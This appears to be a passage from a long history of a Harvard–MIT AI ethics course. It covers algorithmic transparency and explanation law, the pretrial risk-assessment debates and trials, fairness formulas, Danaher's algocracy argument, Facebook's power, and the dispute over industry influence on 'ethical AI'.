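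In *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford described ten limits of transparency. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what they learn. It can expose vulnerable people to harm, and an organisation can hide important facts in a mass of documents. It also puts the work of checking on individuals, who may not have the time or training. Even a system's builders may not understand its code, and the system may have changed by the time anyone inspects it. Ananny and Crawford concluded that accountability had to cover the people and institutions around a program as well as the program itself.

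Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi called for more precise regulation and for better ways to certify, explain and audit systems that people can't easily understand in *Transparent, explainable, and accountable AI for robotics* (2017). They doubted that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gave people a real right to have a decision explained. Auditing had the best record at the time of the remedies they listed. ProPublica had audited COMPAS from its scores and public records without seeing the formula.

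Wachter later spoke to the 2019 course about another method, the counterfactual explanation, which tells someone what would have changed the decision. In an example from the class notes in Ito's *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns $30,000 a year and explains that it would have approved the loan at an income of $45,000. The applicant learns the reason for the refusal, can challenge the decision if the bank got the income wrong, and knows what income to aim for. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

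But the applicant learns only how one decision depended on one fact. If the bank approved people from another neighbourhood at $38,000, neither group could tell from their explanations. A smaller debt might also have changed the decision, so the bank can choose which explanation to give, and one about income may not help someone who can't earn more. Counterfactual explanations are a good way to help people contest or improve their own results, but finding discrimination requires an audit of many decisions.

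European law has since moved towards Wachter's proposal. In 2019 Ito noted that even Wachter seemed unsure whether the GDPR could require companies to provide such explanations. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The GDPR's main limits apply to decisions made without real human involvement, so a company could otherwise avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the score suggested.

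The court went further in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the agency had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, telling her how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests, whereas Loomis got only a warning that the formula was secret.

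The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, when a decision seriously affects someone. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A delay would weaken the right in practice, because a bank would struggle to explain a system whose maker hasn't yet had to document it.

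### From the class to the legislature

Zittrain and Ito had taken a position on risk assessment before the course began. In October 2017, the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would have required courts to use a risk assessment tool in pretrial decisions. On 9 November, *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz et al., 2017) urged lawmakers to study the subject first. Ito and Zittrain were among its 11 signatories, all from Harvard or MIT.

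They accepted that such tools might sometimes improve on existing practice, but they wanted the state to do five things:

- set criteria for fairness, including rules for factors such as housing that can stand in for race;
- test any tool regularly against local results, with independent oversight;
- train judges and others to interpret the scores;
- separate different risks, since someone who may miss court because of mental illness is not necessarily violent;
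- consider building its own tool, and set strict conditions for buying one.

On the last point, they cited the voting machines that American local governments bought after the disputed 2000 election. Many of those governments were still stuck with unreliable machines and with vendors who used intellectual property claims to obstruct audits. The letter also pointed out that the cutoff for a "high risk" score is a matter of policy, not mathematics.

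In *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues opposed any requirement to adopt a tool, partly because courts might find it hard to abandon one later. According to Harvard Law School, in February 2018 the researchers endorsed a House version of the bill that set up a commission instead. The governor signed a law setting up a bail reform special commission in April, the month the course ended. The commission had to evaluate the existing Massachusetts bail system and recommend improvements. It's hard to know how much the researchers' letters contributed to this outcome.

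Ito and Zittrain had a more basic objection to prediction itself. In *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017), they and three Media Lab researchers argued that the debate about bias had missed the question of what the tools were for. They pointed out that a factor can predict crime without causing it. For example, intensive policing may lead to both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment would then predict arrest, but treating the resentment with therapy would not reduce arrests while the policing continued.

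They wanted researchers to use machine learning to find possible causes of crime and then test remedies, ideally in randomised trials like those for new drugs. They also warned that jail can weaken people's family ties and cause them to lose their jobs, making further crime more likely. A tool that recommends jail for high-risk people could then help cause the crimes it predicts.

This is a good account of what courts should want to know, but it is less useful to a judge who has to decide about a defendant now. Even if a trial shows that supervision works on average, someone still has to choose who gets it, and that choice usually involves a prediction.

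Zittrain later took a firmer public position. In July 2019, he was one of 27 researchers who signed a statement warning that pretrial tools had serious technical flaws (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). The signatories said that no existing tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's.

### The Dane County trial

James Greiner, a Harvard law professor, was more hopeful. He told Harvard Law School that he was willing to try the scores as "a way to improve upon unguided human best guesses", and he was already testing one, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. It scores defendants on nine factors, mainly their criminal record and age. Its scoring method is public, unlike that of COMPAS. The county combined the scores with its own policies to recommend release with or without cash bail.

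*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment, run from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, in which court officials saw the assessment only if the case number ended in an even digit. This made the two sets of cases comparable, so any consistent difference between them was probably due to the tool.

The final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), were disappointing. The officials' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, officials released 45% without cash bail when they saw the assessment and 58% when they did not. But 28% of defendants were accused of a new offence before their case ended when officials saw the assessment, compared with 27% when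 they did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change measurably either.

Greiner's team had two likely explanations. The scores didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If that estimate is right, even a perfect forecast would have achieved little.

Letting the tool decide alone would probably have led to worse decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, estimated from interim data that the tool would have required bail more often than human officials did from people who would not have offended. A large language model they tested also did worse than the officials.

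In the same team's Utah trial, judges were usually harsher than the tool when the two disagreed, the reverse of the pattern in Dane County. In about half of all cases, Utah judges imposed cash bail despite a recommendation to release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they released about 24% of defendants without bail when they saw the assessment and 18% when they did not. The same scoring formula had different effects on decisions in the two places, so a tool's effect seems to depend heavily on local judges and on the rules that turn scores into recommendations.

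Greiner's team found no harm to racial fairness in Dane County, so the trials don't support the worst fears about the tools. However, they support the main argument of "Interventions over Predictions". In *Triage Score*, Greiner and his co-authors criticise risk scores for estimating only what will happen if a court does nothing. A judge also needs to know whether bail would prevent a crime, make one more likely or have no effect. Dozens of American jurisdictions were still giving judges the Public Safety Assessment in June 2026.

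### Can fairness be a formula?

The 2019 course returned to fairness with two guests who disagreed about it. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, had written "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein. They argued that discrimination is hard to prove mainly because people may hide their reasons or not know them. An investigator can't rerun a manager's decision with a different applicant, but can change one fact in a program's input and see how the output changes.

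The four authors also thought that programs should sometimes use race or sex. If managers consistently give men better ratings than equally good women, a program that uses those ratings without data on employees' sex will copy the bias. Including that data may allow the program to correct for it.

Rodrigo Ochigame, then a doctoral student at MIT and later a critic of industry influence on AI ethics, brought a draft called "The Illusion of Algorithmic Fairness". Ochigame traced attempts to turn fairness into mathematics back to about 1700 and argued that each one reflected the politics of its time. On this view, an algorithm can't be fair or unfair apart from its social setting. Predictive policing, for example, forecasts where police will go rather than where crime will happen.

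Ito thought the debate showed how much the starting question matters. Working on better and fairer predictions makes sense if rearrest mostly measures a person's behaviour, but if it mostly measures police practice, the bigger question is whether the system should be jailing these people at all.

The COMPAS case supports part of each guest's argument. Because the tool scored every defendant, ProPublica could count its mistakes by race, which would have been much harder with judges' private hunches. But a court couldn't use that count to decide which mistakes to equalise, or whether arrests were the right thing to predict. Formulas can help find unfairness once people have agreed what it is, and in this case they hadn't. Mullainathan agreed to come back for a longer discussion with Ito's team on AI in criminal justice.

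## Company power and the dispute over industry influence

Companies owned most of the systems the course studied. The 27 February class, on ownership, control and access, dealt with the power this gave them. Ito and Zittrain hoped to influence those companies as well as study them. In 2019 a researcher from Ito's group argued that the companies had mostly influenced the academics instead.

### The threat of algocracy

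The main philosophical reading was *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) by the legal scholar John Danaher. He used "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information used to make decisions and limit how people can take part in those decisions. A tax office that audits whoever its software picks out is already partly algocratic, even if an official signs the letters.

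Danaher set privacy aside and asked whether people could understand such decisions. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modelled this argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund argued that good results alone don't make a government legitimate. If they did, the best-informed people should hold all the power. He thought a government must also justify its rules in terms that the people living under them can understand. Danaher thought software was even more likely than experts to fail this test.

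Danaher illustrated the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space. Very different products sit side by side, so workers can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. They know the purpose is efficiency, but nobody can keep track of the details. He feared that governments would drift into the same position by adopting one useful system after another.

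Danaher argued that a state that coerces people has to let them examine and criticise the factors it uses. He therefore rejected the reply that citizens need only a rough understanding, such as knowing that the tax office's software looks for likely evaders but not what triggers an audit. Trade secrets, machine learning and the habit of building new programs on top of old ones make those factors hard to examine and criticise.

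Danaher didn't want to abandon the software, which can catch more tax evaders and might be less prejudiced than officials. But he doubted that any single method of keeping people involved would work. Human review requires experts, so citizens would end up deferring to them. Personal AI assistants might not help either, because an assistant that works best when its owner defers to it doesn't restore the owner's understanding. In chess, he noted, top-ranked players could handicap a human-computer team because they were too inclined to overrule the computer.

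*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to some further wrong, such as a violation of people's rights. This view fits ordinary reactions better than Danaher's does. Few people mind that they can't follow how a city times its traffic lights, but Eric Loomis had good reason to object to a secret risk score, because he couldn't check it for errors. Danaher's first premise is too broad, but it is convincing for decisions that people may need to contest.

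### Data, talent and start-ups

Danaher was less concerned with who owned the algorithms, but several other readings were about the owners. Ito and Zittrain assigned an *Economist* article on Silicon Valley's fight for talent and universities' struggle to keep it, and a CB Insights piece on the rush by Google, Baidu, Intel and Apple to buy AI start-ups. Another reading covered antitrust law, and an optional one described Google as a "data monopolist" that threatened the economy.

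These advantages reinforce each other. A company with more users collects more data, which can improve its products and attract more users. It uses its profits to hire researchers and buy start-ups that might have become rivals. Zittrain later told Etulain and colleagues that advances would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs". Computing power was becoming another barrier, and by 2019 academics were warning in the *New York Times* that universities could not compete.

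At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. Governments have gained some power over the companies. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let the Commission police what the companies do, but don't make the market less concentrated. They also leave citizens relying on expert regulators, the compromise that Danaher disliked.

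### Facebook and "appropriate distance"

Facebook was the course's main example of a powerful company. The readings for 27 February included the company's paper on propaganda campaigns and a journalist's account of Facebook working out her family secrets and refusing to tell her how. Alex Stamos, Facebook's security chief, visited the class by video. Jessy Lin, an MIT student, told Harvard Law School afterwards that he had given her a more nuanced view of how the company dealt with fake news. She said it was putting "a lot of manpower and effort into these problems", but that they were obviously very complex.

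Students could hardly have got this inside view from the readings. But a company in trouble would most like its critics to notice its effort. Facebook had 2.1 billion users at the time, and the company's effort doesn't settle who should decide what they see.

In a 2014 article for *The New Republic*, Zittrain warned that Facebook could adjust its news feed to depress turnout for candidates it opposed, perhaps without anyone finding out. Harvard Law School wrote that the world had caught up with him after the 2016 American election. That is only partly right, because Zittrain had warned about what Facebook itself could do, and in 2016 Russian propagandists exploited the platform from outside. He also pointed out that defending against propaganda means changing what users see, which can affect legitimate political debate. Fighting propaganda therefore requires a company to use much the same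 power he had warned about.

Consent offers little protection against such power, since users can't agree to or refuse changes they don't know about. In class, Zittrain had criticised American privacy law for relying on choice, and Ito had suggested a duty of care like a doctor's. Zittrain had already worked on a similar idea with the Yale law professor Jack Balkin. They wanted the law to treat internet companies as "information fiduciaries", which would owe a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. According to Etulain and colleagues, this work supported the Data Care Act, a bill that Senator Brian Schatz proposed in 2018 and that was reintroduced in 2021. It would have barred companies from knowingly harming their users and had the Federal Trade Commission enforce the ban.

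One weakness of the analogy with medicine is that doctors are paid to treat their patients, while advertisers pay Facebook to reach its users. A strict duty of loyalty to users would threaten the company's main source of income, and a mild one might change very little.

Zittrain didn't want to wait for legislation. He told Harvard Law School that the Initiative would build relationships with companies such as Twitter and Facebook while keeping "the appropriate distance from them", so that it could report independently on what it saw. He hoped to persuade Facebook to open its news feed so that anybody could write "a recipe for what gets seen".

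The Media Lab had already built a small version of this. Its website Gobo gathered people's social media posts in one place, let them control the filters and showed them how the filters worked. This answers part of Danaher's worry, because users can understand the selection and change it. But a tool like Gobo can only filter the posts that platforms let it have, so the companies can still block it. When Facebook made an announcement in 2019 about explaining to users why they saw particular posts, the Gobo team took this as a sign that the company was paying attention. That is weak evidence of influence, since the team was guessing at Facebook's reasons.

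The two institutions had unusual access to Facebook. In 2018 people from both attended a dinner with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to give their views on AI and content moderation before he testified to Congress. Facebook also translated the Berkman Klein Center's educational materials on AI into more than 30 languages. Keeping a distance from companies was harder. Etulain and colleagues found that some of the Fund's grantees couldn't speak openly about their effect on companies because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared damaging the relationship. These researchers may learn more about a company than outsiders do, but they can't report it freely.

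### Ochigame's charge

On 20 December 2019, The Intercept published *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* by Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's group on AI ethics. Ochigame left on 15 August 2019, so the job began around June 2018, about two months after the last class of the 2018 course. The article doesn't mention the course or Zittrain.

Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial products. In this account, companies can accept voluntary principles, or laws that require technical fixes such as tests for bias, but they oppose laws that restrict or ban a product. Research that treats injustice as a matter of bias and fairness makes technical fixes look sufficient, and universities give that research credibility. Ochigame's main example was facial recognition. Several cities had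 banned its use by government, while Microsoft lobbied for milder legislation, most notably in Washington state.

The best-documented part of the article concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and the Media Lab joined. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk assessment tools. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of these tools. They objected that the draft treated the tools as a technical problem that better data could solve, and they urged Ito to leave the Partnership.

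Ochigame quoted several emails from this dispute. In one, Ito told David Siegel, a hedge fund manager and possible donor, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that didn't seem to work well. Ochigame also described a January 2019 meeting where Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing". In a message before the meeting, Ito wrote that Suleyman had meant the group to be more substantive. The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership.

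The emails are good evidence that Ito privately shared much of the criticism and stayed anyway, but weaker evidence of what the companies intended. Ochigame inferred a lobbying strategy from the timing of corporate ethics announcements, Microsoft's lobbying and the industry's links with research institutes. Ochigame also wrote that most well-funded work on ethical AI matched the industry's agenda, but gave no count.

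The bail dispute doesn't fit the theory well. As Ochigame acknowledged, none of the big companies in the Partnership sold pretrial risk assessment tools, so they had little to lose if California rejected the tools. They could have gained from a general preference for fixing algorithms instead of banning them, because they sold facial recognition. But an ordinary compromise among members who disagreed would explain the draft about as well.

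The Partnership's final report was also tougher than Ochigame's description suggests. The Partnership's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019), described "serious shortcomings" in the tools. Legal Futures' *AI tools "too biased" for sentencing decisions* reported that an overwhelming majority of the experts thought current tools were not ready to be used in decisions to jail people. Peter Eckersley, who worked on the report, wrote on his homepage that the group couldn't agree on whether courts should ever use such tools, but did agree on requirements for them. Ochigame's complaint is still partly valid, since a list of requirements implies that a tool could eventually meet them.

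Ito and Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. None of them seems to have published a reply since. Access Now, a digital rights group that also received money from the Fund, later gave the critics some support. It left the Partnership in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership had changed the attitudes of its corporate members.

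### The Initiative's record

The Initiative had close links to the industry. Reid Hoffman, one of its two largest donors, sat on Microsoft's board. The other, Pierre Omidyar, also funded The Intercept, as the article disclosed. The Fund's first director had previously led Google's public policy work on AI. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Ito was on the board of the Knight Foundation, another donor. His lab was one of the two main recipients. These links created conflicts of interest, but they don't establish that any donor changed a finding.

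Some of the Fund's money went to people seeking the kind of law that Ochigame wanted. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) received $500,000 for a campaign against government use of facial recognition. Etulain and colleagues credited the campaign with contributing to eight local bans. A fund designed to prevent binding restrictions would probably not have paid for this campaign. But advocacy groups received only 5% of the Fund's money and academic institutions received 80%, so the ACLU's success is weak evidence about the research that most of the money supported.

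Zittrain and Ito's public positions don't fit the charge well either. They had opposed the risk-score mandate in Massachusetts, though they didn't ask for a ban, and they invited Ochigame, a critic of fairness formulas, to the 2019 class.

Ito had gone further in a Harvard lecture on 1 November 2018, almost 14 months before Ochigame's article. The abstract of *The Limits of Ethical A.I.* (Ito, 2018) criticises the promotion of voluntary "responsible practices" over enforceable regulations, the reduction of complex problems to "bias", and attempts to settle political disputes with formulas for fairness. Ochigame later made the same three criticisms, but was already working in Ito's group when Ito gave the lecture and may have influenced it.

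The lecture shows that Ito was willing to criticise the industry's approach in public, but not that he was free of its influence. Ochigame wrote that Ito often raised moral concerns with executives while asking them for money, and that friendly criticism could help academics build business relationships. On this view, Ito risked little by speaking out, and leaving the Partnership would have been a better test of his independence. This is a fair point about Ito, but it isn't enough to test the theory of industry influence, because it allows both silence and criticism to count as evidence for the theory.

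Like Ochigame, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger suspected the companies' motives. In April 2019 he accused them of "ethics washing", according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). He called on universities to take control of the debate from the industry.

Later research supports parts of this worry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 papers and found that work funded by large technology companies had a growing influence on what other researchers cited, even as its presence at top conferences declined. The company-funded work also increasingly cited other industry-funded work. The study covered AI research in general, so it can't show whether company money changes what ethicists conclude.

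Disclosure would make that easier to investigate. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) noted that scientists differ in whether they declare past funding, special access to data or collaboration with a company as competing interests. It called for stricter rules, with penalties for authors who hide such ties, but not for a complete separation of universities from industry. Under such rules, a dinner with Zuckerberg would be less of a problem than an undisclosed agreement not to discuss what a researcher had learned from his company.

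Companies also have more direct ways to shape the law. *A Thematic Analysis of the 2023-2024 Oversight of AI Hearings* (Leach, 2026) examines hearings held by a US Senate subcommittee. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and they used accounts of AI's history and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation. They dismissed alternatives as anything from impractical to anti-American. If companies can make their case to senators in person, academic ethics is probably a smaller part of their influence than Ochigame suggested.

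### Ito's resignation and the end of the joint work

Ito resigned from MIT on 7 September 2019 over his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Director of MIT Media Lab resigns after outcry* reported that Ito had acknowledged taking $525,000 from Epstein for the lab and $1.2 million for his own investment funds. MIT's president, Rafael Reif, ordered an independent investigation. Ito also gave up his visiting professorship at Harvard and his seat on the Knight Foundation's board. Epstein was not among the Fund's announced donors.

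The spring 2019 course seems to have been the last that Ito and Zittrain taught together. The Initiative continued until 2022, but the Media Lab's annual grants covered only 2017 and 2018, so its funding had apparently begun to wind down before the scandal. Etulain and colleagues found that the Initiative's structure and incentives did not lead to lasting collaboration between the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center. By 2022 the two institutions no longer appeared to offer their AI ethics courses.

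Several projects outlasted the partnership. Assembly became part of the new Institute for Rebooting Social Media. The team behind the Dataset Nutrition Label formed an independent organisation, received $230,000 from the Fund and was still working part-time in 2022. The Fund also gave $750,000 to help start The Markup, a newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology. By the end of that grant, The Markup had raised $25 million, nearly as much as the Fund had raised.
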